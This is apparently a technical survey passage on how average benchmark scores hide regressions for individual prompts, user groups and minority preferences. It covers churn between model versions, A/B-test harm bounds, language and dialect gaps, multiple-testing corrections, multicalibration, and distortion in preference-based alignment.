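Suppose a model's score falls by 50 points on one of ten questions, rises by 50 on another and stays the same on the rest. The mean change is zero, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50. Worst-tail degradation resembles conditional value at risk, but it averages the worst changes rather than the worst costs.

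Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four tests. Each model answered every question 20 times without extra text and twice with each of ten extra texts. Chance alone would make both measures positive, because absolute values cannot cancel out and the worst tenth includes the unluckiest results. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by resampling the answers given without extra text, then subtracted it from both measures.

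| Model and test | Mean change (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's mean did not change, but its pass rate on the worst tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. When Zhang and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, that fall shrank to 6.4 points. The largest fall in the study, 53.2 points, came from Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its mean also fell by 3 points, so the decline was partly visible in the average.

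Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run, and then report that it has lost almost no accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same task. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%, and only 17 of the 145 had no such changes. In the most extreme case, compression changed 34 of 198 answers from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

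Churn matters even to someone who cares only about the average, because it determines how large a test has to be. Let d be the share of items on which the two results differ, and m the largest difference in accuracy that the evaluator is willing to ignore. If the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for the number of items that give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence is

n ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

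With the median churn of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the evaluator needs about 1,850 items with pairing and about 7,700 without it.

Models from different developers can have similar accuracy and still disagree often. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with comparable accuracy on MMLU-Pro disagreed on 16% to 66% of its items. Even leading models disagreed with each other on 16% to 38%.

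### Noise and harmless changes

One could object that the changes in these studies are just noise. That is a reasonable worry about Singh's figures, which come from records that mark each item right or wrong rather than from repeated sampling. The objection is weak against Xu and Wu's results, because their procedure found almost nothing when they shuffled the labels.

Zhang and colleagues ran a different check, using half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure how far scores on those questions had fallen. If a question was in the worst tenth by bad luck, its score should recover in the second half. The falls remained large, at 23.5 points for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA.

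A subtler version of the objection is that pass rates drift toward the middle, since a new model can't do better on questions the old one always passed or worse on those it always failed. Cacioli found this pattern in two pairs of models. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite, and a drift toward the middle would not explain that difference.

Real changes can still be harmless. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that allows differences in surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the mean fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under loose scoring. A person reading the answers might not notice any difference, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working. The 0.04-point drop is an average, so answers to some prompts may have got worse under loose scoring too.

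None of these studies measured harm to users. A 6% regression rate could be unimportant on olympiad problems but very serious on questions about drug doses, so evaluators have to read the regressed items as well as count them.

### Can developers predict regressions?

If developers could tell in advance which prompts would get worse, they could send those prompts to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that distinguish these regressions from other prompts in five updates of small open models. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random regression above a random other prompt, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

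On MMLU-Pro, the new model's own confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 when tested only on questions the old model had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Signals that compare the two models' probabilities for the same text often helped on code and harder mathematics, but no signal worked best on every task and update.

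Regressions also aren't just the questions that were hard for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with prediction scores from 0.74 to 0.84, but on HumanEval, a small coding test, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of items to the old model. This repaired some regressions but gave up some of the new model's improvements. Only one of three cases showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand might do worse.

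Developers also can't rely on another model's list of fragile questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changes in pass rate on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of zero between models. A model's uncertainty about a question helped somewhat to predict how much the pass rate on that question would change, but barely helped to predict whether it would rise or fall. For now, developers mostly have to find regressions by testing for them.

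### When each user sees only one version

Paired tests work when both models can answer the same prompt and someone can score the answers. To measure user satisfaction, developers usually run an A/B test instead, assigning each user at random to the old or the new version. They can compare the two satisfaction rates, but they can't observe how a user of one version would have reacted to the other.

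Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies what such a test can reveal about the fraction negatively affected. Here this is the share of users who would be satisfied with the old version but not with the new one. Imagine that we knew how every user would react to both versions:

| | Satisfied with new | Not satisfied with new |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with old | a | b |
| Not satisfied with old | c | d |

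The letters are shares of all users, and b is the fraction negatively affected. The A/B test estimates only two sums, the old satisfaction rate p₀ = a + b and the new rate p₁ = a + c. Subtracting one from the other gives b = p₀ − p₁ + c. Since c cannot be negative, b is at least p₀ − p₁. It also cannot exceed p₀, the share satisfied with the old version, or 1 − p₁, the share not satisfied with the new one. Therefore

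max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ b ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Suppose satisfaction rises from 60% to 65%. The fraction negatively affected then lies between 0 and 35%, and both extremes are possible:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses | 60% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| As many as possible lose | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0% |

Both populations produce satisfaction rates of 60% and 65%, so an A/B test cannot distinguish them however many users take part. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to 2004 work by Gadbury and colleagues. Kallus narrows them as far as possible using what the developer knew about each user before the test. The method computes the bounds separately for each group of users with the same features, then averages the results.

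Suppose that in the same test, satisfaction rose from 60% to 70% among 90% of users and fell from 60% to 20% among the other 10%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%. In the larger group, the fraction negatively affected is between 0 and 30%. In the smaller group it is between 40% and 60%. Averaging the two gives

lower bound = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

upper bound = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33

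At least 4% of all users must therefore be worse off, although the average went up. Apart from sampling error, the user features establish that some users were harmed, which was only a possibility without them. They still don't show exactly how many, even within the smaller group. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a subgroup's average effect compares two means and does not count the individuals who got worse.

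Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. Without data on the participants, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero. With such data, the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval were both above zero, so the change would leave some people worse off, though the method cannot identify them.

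With language models, this measure may count some people as negatively affected only because they were unlucky. Suppose the two versions are identical, and each satisfies every user with probability 0.6, independently. Then 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of users would be satisfied with the old version's answer but not with the new one's. A high upper bound is therefore weak evidence of harm. A lower bound above zero is much stronger, because it requires satisfaction to fall among users with the same features, which random variation between answers would not cause in a large test.

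Similar bounds exist for graded scores. Yan and colleagues use a form in which the upper bound on the share that gets worse is 1 minus the largest fall, at any cutoff, in the share of scores at or below that cutoff. In the earlier example where the new model was better at every rank but worse on 99 of 100 prompts, the share of scores at or below a cutoff never falls by more than 1 percentage point. The upper bound is then 99%, which is exactly the share of prompts that got worse.

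### Counting losses without weighing them

The fraction negatively affected counts a slight disappointment the same as a disaster. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that this can lead to inconsistent decisions, using a hypothetical example with three options for treating latent tuberculosis and outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
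|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics makes at most half of the patients worse off, and so does switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A developer who accepts every upgrade that helps at least as many users as it hurts could therefore, after two upgrades, have a model that is worse for most users than the original.

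Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. This always gives a consistent ranking and accounts for the size of each loss. If the values are simply the ranks from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, even though a sixth of the patients die under one of them. A different scale could give death much more weight, but enough small gains could still offset it. A developer who reports the number and size of the regressions along with the mean change at least lets readers see that trade-off.

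## Testing groups of prompts and users separately

An evaluator needs many answers per prompt to find which individual prompts got worse, and the results apply only to the prompts tested. Groups are easier to test. For example, an evaluator can pool the results for all Hindi prompts and compare their failure rate with that of all other prompts. This reveals a loss that falls mainly on one group if the evaluator picked the right group and has enough prompts from it.

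### How much an average limits a group

If a group makes up a share w of the prompts, an overall failure rate of f allows a failure rate of up to f/w in that group, as in the earlier example of the emergency prompts.

| Group's share of prompts | Highest possible failure rate when 1% of all prompts fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

A model that passes 99% of a test could therefore fail half of the prompts in a 2% group.

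The overall failure rate is a weighted average, f = w × g + (1 − w) × h, where w is the group's share of the test set, g is the group's failure rate, and h is the rate for all other prompts. An evaluator who knows h can calculate g, but when w is small, small errors in f or h cause large errors in g. Suppose the group makes up 2% of the test set and the other 98% of prompts fail at a rate of 0.8%. If the overall rate is 1%, then g = (0.01 − 0.98 × 0.008)/0.02, or 10.8%. If the overall rate is 1.1%, g is 15.8%. It is therefore much better to test the group directly. Because w is the group's share of the test set, a test without any Hindi prompts implies nothing about the failure rate in Hindi, however many people use the model in that language.

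### Which groups get worse answers

In the best-known group test, *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

Early tests of language models found similar gaps. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2024) reported worse answers for users with less education or weaker English, and the largest drops for users with both. Haq and Saldías explain in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) that this experiment placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. They also describe work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models spoke well of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race but made negative judgments about people who wrote in African American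 English.

Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have gaps too. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. The agents got each task in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap (points) |
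|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Giving Claude three attempts makes it look better than it would to most users, who ask once. Its gap was 14.0 points with one attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed.

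Some of the gap comes from the test itself. In one task, the translation turned event titles into job titles, and Claude failed every attempt in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese but passed every attempt in English. Caciolai and colleagues had AI agents diagnose a sample of Claude's failures. They estimate that Claude's own errors explain 55% of its gap, translation defects 35% and grading mistakes 10%. Human reviewers agreed with 128 of 140 diagnoses. So Claude's real disadvantage outside English is probably not much more than half the measured one. There is no such breakdown for the other six agents.

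Larger models don't clearly close the gap. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the difference between English and the average for the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 12.7 for the largest. But scores rose in every language, and the average for the other languages rose from about 55% of the English score to about 60%. The largest model solved 31.6% of tasks in English and only 9.2% in Hindi, so an average over ten languages can also hide a low score in one of them.

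Open-ended answers also differ by language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The grader was another language model, which might have preferred English. To check this, the researchers translated some answers in each direction, and English answers translated into Hindi still scored better than Hindi answers translated into English.

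Many people write to models in English although it isn't their first language. To simulate this, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at four levels of skill. They varied the level separately for five qualities, including spelling, vocabulary and content. They collected answers from 34 open models to 5,000 of these prompts, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Raising one quality by one level was associated with a grade 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, while using a model ten times larger was associated with a grade about 0.21 points higher.

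Content, which measures how relevant and well developed the ideas in a prompt are, had one of the largest effects. A vague request would probably get a worse answer in any language, so this effect may have little to do with English. The other large effect came from mechanics, which covers spelling, punctuation and formatting, and is harder to attribute to something other than English.

### Dialect and stated identity

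In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammatical rules to rewrite test questions in six dialects of English. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71.5% in standard American English to 68.7% in Singaporean English. They also report a much larger drop of 11.2 points, but only for questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, where accuracy can only fall. Together, the two figures imply that about 8% of all questions changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The 2.8-point drop is the better measure of the overall loss in accuracy, while the 8% is how often a user would get a wrong answer in the dialect to a question the model answered correctly in standard English.

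Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity in over 24,000 answers from two open models. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave the same task with an instruction in African American English or Singlish. For Black users, stating their identity led to more refusals and to answers that were less similar to a reference text. Writing in dialect had the opposite effect, with almost no refusals, but the answers contained more negative content. An evaluator who measured only refusals would have concluded that dialect speakers were served better. Each dialect had only one instruction template, so the results may partly reflect its particular wording.

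*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and did so more strongly when a prompt named the group than when it contained the dialect. For African American English, Hofmann and colleagues had found stronger negative associations with the dialect than with the named group. A test that names a group may therefore miss bias against the way its members write, and vice versa.

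### A good group result can hide a bad one

Suppose an evaluator tests equal numbers of medical and legal prompts in English and Hindi.

| Pass rate | English | Hindi | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Legal | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Both topics | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model fails 35% of Hindi medical prompts and 35% of English legal prompts, but testing by language alone or by topic alone finds no gap. Kearns and colleagues (2018) called it "fairness gerrymandering" when a model satisfies a fairness rule for each feature separately but treats combinations of features badly. The f/w limit applies here too. The model fails 20% of Hindi prompts, and half of all Hindi prompts are medical, so it could fail up to 40% of Hindi medical prompts.

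As the number of features grows, there are soon too many combinations to test each one. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so a test with 10,000 prompts would have an average of about ten prompts for each. Kearns and colleagues instead train an algorithm to search for the combination with the largest violation. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, although practical methods may work well.

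Even this search can use only the features that someone has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found "hidden stratification" in medical imaging models, in which a labelled category contains unlabelled subtypes with very different error rates. One model detected collapsed lungs well in patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, but less well in patients without one. Patients without a drain need the diagnosis more, and the pooled result hid how poorly the model performed on them.

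### Finding weak prompt types automatically

Language benchmarks can hide subtypes in the same way. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a case in which an overall score of 54% on a mathematics test concealed scores from 27% to 74% on different topics. Their own method looks for weaknesses that nobody has labelled. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each concept, they compute

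concept score = sum of (question score × concept activation) / sum of concept activations

Suppose a concept's activation is 0.8 on a question the model gets wrong, 0.2 on one it gets right, and zero on all others. The concept's score is then 0.2.

On Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, the method found low scores for concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests and formatting historical dates. It also found 314 concepts missing from the benchmarks, including regulatory compliance. But it can't find a weakness in a concept that the autoencoder doesn't represent. Bohacek and colleagues warn that a concept may have a low score only because it tends to occur in hard questions.

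Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, start from the questions instead. They cluster questions for which a model predicts similar answers, then measure its accuracy aᵢ in each cluster. A single score called harmony summarizes how uniform the results are. The calculation gives each cluster a weight

pᵢ proportional to wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

where wᵢ is the cluster's share of the questions, μ is the overall accuracy, and b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between clusters. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum. It equals 1 when all clusters have the same size and accuracy. In a study of 19 benchmarks, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that biology questions dominated the science test ARC-Easy, so its overall score revealed little about physics or geography.

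Harmony is useful for judging benchmarks, but it can mislead a developer who compares two versions of a model, and the separate pass rates are far more informative. The old version of the earlier assistant passed at rates of 0.90 on everyday prompts, 0.80 on prompts in less common languages and 0.90 on emergency prompts. The new version's rates are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. With these groups as the clusters, harmony *rises* from about 0.10 to 0.20, even though the new version's results are much less equal. This happens because b grows with the spread, so the formula penalizes gaps less when they are large.

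### What fifty prompts can establish

Narrow groups are usually small. If a model passes 40 of a group's 50 prompts, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from 69% to 91%. That formula is unreliable for small samples. If the model had passed all 50, the margin would be zero, even though the model could still fail on other prompts in the group.

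The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With an observed rate p, n prompts and z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 40 of 50 prompts pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 67% to 89%. If all 50 pass, it runs from 93% to 100%, so the model could still fail on one in every 14 prompts. To reduce the margin of error to 2 percentage points at a pass rate of 80%, the evaluator would need about 1,540 prompts from this group. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample would have to contain about 77,000 prompts to include that many. The evaluator would need far fewer prompts by collecting extra ones from the group itself and correcting for this when computing the overall rate.

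Sometimes extra prompts aren't available. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, then use an empirical Bayes estimate, which borrows information from other groups. They first fit a regression that predicts a group's pass rate from features such as its topic and the model's confidence. They then combine the prediction with the observed rate:

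estimate = B × predicted rate + (1 − B) × observed rate

B = σ² / (σ² + A)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and A measures how far groups' true rates tend to be from their predicted rates. The method estimates A from all the groups together.

In the example, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. If the regression predicts 0.89 and A is 0.0016, then B is two-thirds and the estimate is 0.86. With 1,000 prompts and the same observed rate, B would be only 0.09 and the estimate would be 0.81. The larger the group, the more its estimate depends on its own results rather than on the prediction.

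In tests on four small language models, this reduced the mean squared error by about 30% on average compared with using each group's own rate, and the confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. But these are averages over groups, and a group that is unusually bad for reasons the regression misses will tend to look better than it is. If the model really passes only 80% of the prompts in the example, the estimate of 86% is six percentage points too high. For a high-stakes group, a developer should report the observed rate and its interval alongside the empirical Bayes estimate.

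### With enough groups, some will always look bad

A developer could rightly object that group tests are almost certain to flag some group by chance if the evaluator ignores how many groups there are. Suppose a model is equally good on 100 groups, and the evaluator runs an independent test on each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, five groups will look bad, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

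The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 groups, the evaluator flags a group only if its p-value is at most 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real problems harder to detect. Suppose the normal pass rate is 90% and each group has 50 prompts. An evaluator who tests a single group for a lower rate would flag it if at least 10 prompts failed. With 100 groups and the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator would flag a group only if at least 14 failed.

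The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used to find regressions, is less strict because it limits only the share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05/100. The procedure flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
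|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 |

If all the later p-values are also above their thresholds, the procedure flags three groups, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first. Zhou and colleagues use this procedure to control the false discovery rate when they compare the effects of fluency across types of writing task.

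Corrections for multiple testing work only if the evaluator counts every group tested, including those that an automatic search tried and discarded. A simpler approach is to search for weak groups in one half of the data and test the few worst ones on the other half. A group that passes a corrected test may still have a serious problem, particularly if it has only 50 prompts. If the prompts are about medical emergencies, a suspicious result is a good reason to collect more of them even when it isn't statistically significant.

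### Multicalibration

Group tests can also improve a model's estimates of its own reliability. A developer might use a predictor that estimates the probability that an answer will pass to decide which answers a person should check. The predictor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of all prompts with a prediction of 0.8 pass. Calibration is another claim about an average. If 800 of 1,000 prompts with a prediction of 0.8 pass, the predictor is calibrated on them, even if 100 of those prompts are in Hindi and only 50 of the Hindi prompts pass.

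Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) proposed a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires the predictions to be approximately right within every group on a list, at every level of prediction. The groups may overlap. A basic version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Sort the prompts into bins by predicted probability.
2. For each group and bin, compute the average result minus the average prediction.
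3. If the difference is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift the predictions for that group's prompts in that bin by the difference.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

In the example, the pass rate for the Hindi prompts minus their prediction is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so their predictions fall to 0.5. Of the other 900 prompts, 750 pass, a rate of 83.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, their predictions can stay at 0.8.

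A correction for Hindi prompts may disturb the predictions for medical prompts, since some prompts are both, so the algorithm has to check the groups again. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the mean squared error, which is at most 1 at the start and can't go below zero. Shifting the predictions for a share m of all prompts by their average error Δ lowers the mean squared error by m × Δ², which here is 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009. If the algorithm ignores cells with less than 1% of the prompts and differences under 5 points, it needs at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections.

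Multicalibration helps the developer see more accurately where the model is unreliable, but it does not improve the answers themselves. The developer can use this information to send more Hindi answers to a person or retrain the model with extra weight on its worst groups. Like any claim about groups, multicalibration covers only averages over the listed groups. If the groups are small, the algorithm may fit chance differences in the data, so the developer needs to check the result on new prompts.

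### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers, the organizations that use these systems, instructions that cover accuracy and its limits. The instructions must also include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific persons or groups on which it is meant to be used, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

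This duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for that article.

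Article 13 requires providers to give information, but it does not set a minimum pass rate for any group or a maximum gap between groups. It also does not specify which groups to test, how many prompts to use or whether to test combinations. A provider could report results by language and by topic, as in the example with medical and legal prompts, and miss the failures in both combinations. Harmonised standards could eventually fill in some of these details, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management.

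## How training on average approval can fail minorities

Some gaps that show up in group tests begin in training. Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled choices of all their raters, which turns any disagreement between raters into a single score. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision.

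### How pooled choices treat disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. An answer's utility is its value to a particular user, here on an invented scale from 0 to 1.

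| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |

B is better on average, but if every rater picks the answer they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A a reward about 1.39 higher than B's (ln(0.8/0.2)), and training makes A more likely for everyone. This gap would be the same if all raters were alike and each picked A 80% of the time.

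Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers, assuming raters see every pair equally often.

This is different from majority rule. Suppose the data also contain four mediocre answers. The majority ranks them below both A and B, while the minority ranks them below B but above A. A wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other five answers, so its Borda count is 80%. B wins only 20% against A but 100% against each mediocre answer, for an average of 84%. The reward model now scores B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Whether the minority gets its preferred answer can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to include.

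Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling works well when raters' disagreement follows the same distribution for every answer, because the Borda ranking then generally matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when a few raters care much more than the others about a particular answer.

A better method of fitting can't solve this in general, because these choices don't show how strongly people feel. If the low-income students' utilities were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average (0.58 against 0.52). Strong preferences could be given extra weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

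*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how group size affects a single reward model. GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with conflicting preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the training data. Accuracy is how often the reward model correctly predicts which of two answers a group prefers. The last column averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted by their ratio in the training data.

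| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. A developer who tested it on raters in the same ratio would find an overall accuracy of 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups.

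Developers can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one number. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The method thus detected the mix of standards, although the data didn't label them. It is less clear that it would detect a small group of users with unusual needs.

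### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Real raters are inconsistent, and this helps, because people make more mistakes when they barely care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the user's utility, and a higher β means more consistent choices. In the college example, A wins 47% of comparisons when β is 1, so the reward model correctly prefers B. When β is 10, A wins 58%, so the reward model wrongly prefers A. The low-income students' preference is ten times as strong as the high-income students'. When β is 1, the low-income students' choices are about nine times as far from 50–50 as the high-income students', which is enough to outweigh a majority four times their size. When β is 10, they are only about twice as far.

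Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

The distortion of a training method is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations of users, given unlimited data. For the college example alone, a model that always gives answer A has a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

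D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. With β = 5, suppose 2.5% of users have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all others. The remaining users have a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for every other answer. Every comparison comes out 50–50, so the special answer can't be identified from any amount of comparison data, even though giving it to everyone would produce about 2.5 times as much average utility as any other answer.

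One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary RLHF looked much worse at first, because Gölz and colleagues found cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and those that the model gave before RLHF. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, the best possible rate up to a constant. According to the paper's plain-language summary, RLHF does not usually break down just because users have different preferences.

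That conclusion is about average utility, so even a model with a distortion of 1 can serve a minority badly. If only 5% of the students had low incomes, answer A would have the higher average (0.57 against 0.525). The best model by this measure would choose answer A, which gives those students no utility.

### A distortion guarantee for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives a stronger guarantee. The developer lists groups of users in advance, and these may overlap. The system has to know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and it can give different groups different mixes of answers. As in the work of Gölz and colleagues, each user supplies one comparison and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for all users. The theory covers a single prompt with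 a fixed list of candidate answers.

GLHF, a method from Brodkey and colleagues, keeps a mix of answers and a weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. After each comparison, it updates all of that user's groups. Training a separate model for each group would not work, because someone who is both over 60 and a parent belongs to two groups but can receive only one answer. A separate model for every combination of groups would need far too much data.

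They prove that, with high probability, the following holds for every group at once:

group's average utility ≥ (best average for that group) / D − 2ε/β

D is the same limit as before. The "best average" is the highest average this group could get from any single mix of answers close enough to the original model. The error ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(Tp), where T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of users. If a group's members agree on a favorite answer, the group's distortion can approach 1.

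The guarantee needs a lot of data for small groups. For a group with 2% of users, the error term 2ε/β is still about 0.64 after a million comparisons, on a scale where utility can't exceed 1. This assumes four answers, six groups, 95% confidence, β = 1 and the same limit on change from the original model as in the experiments below.

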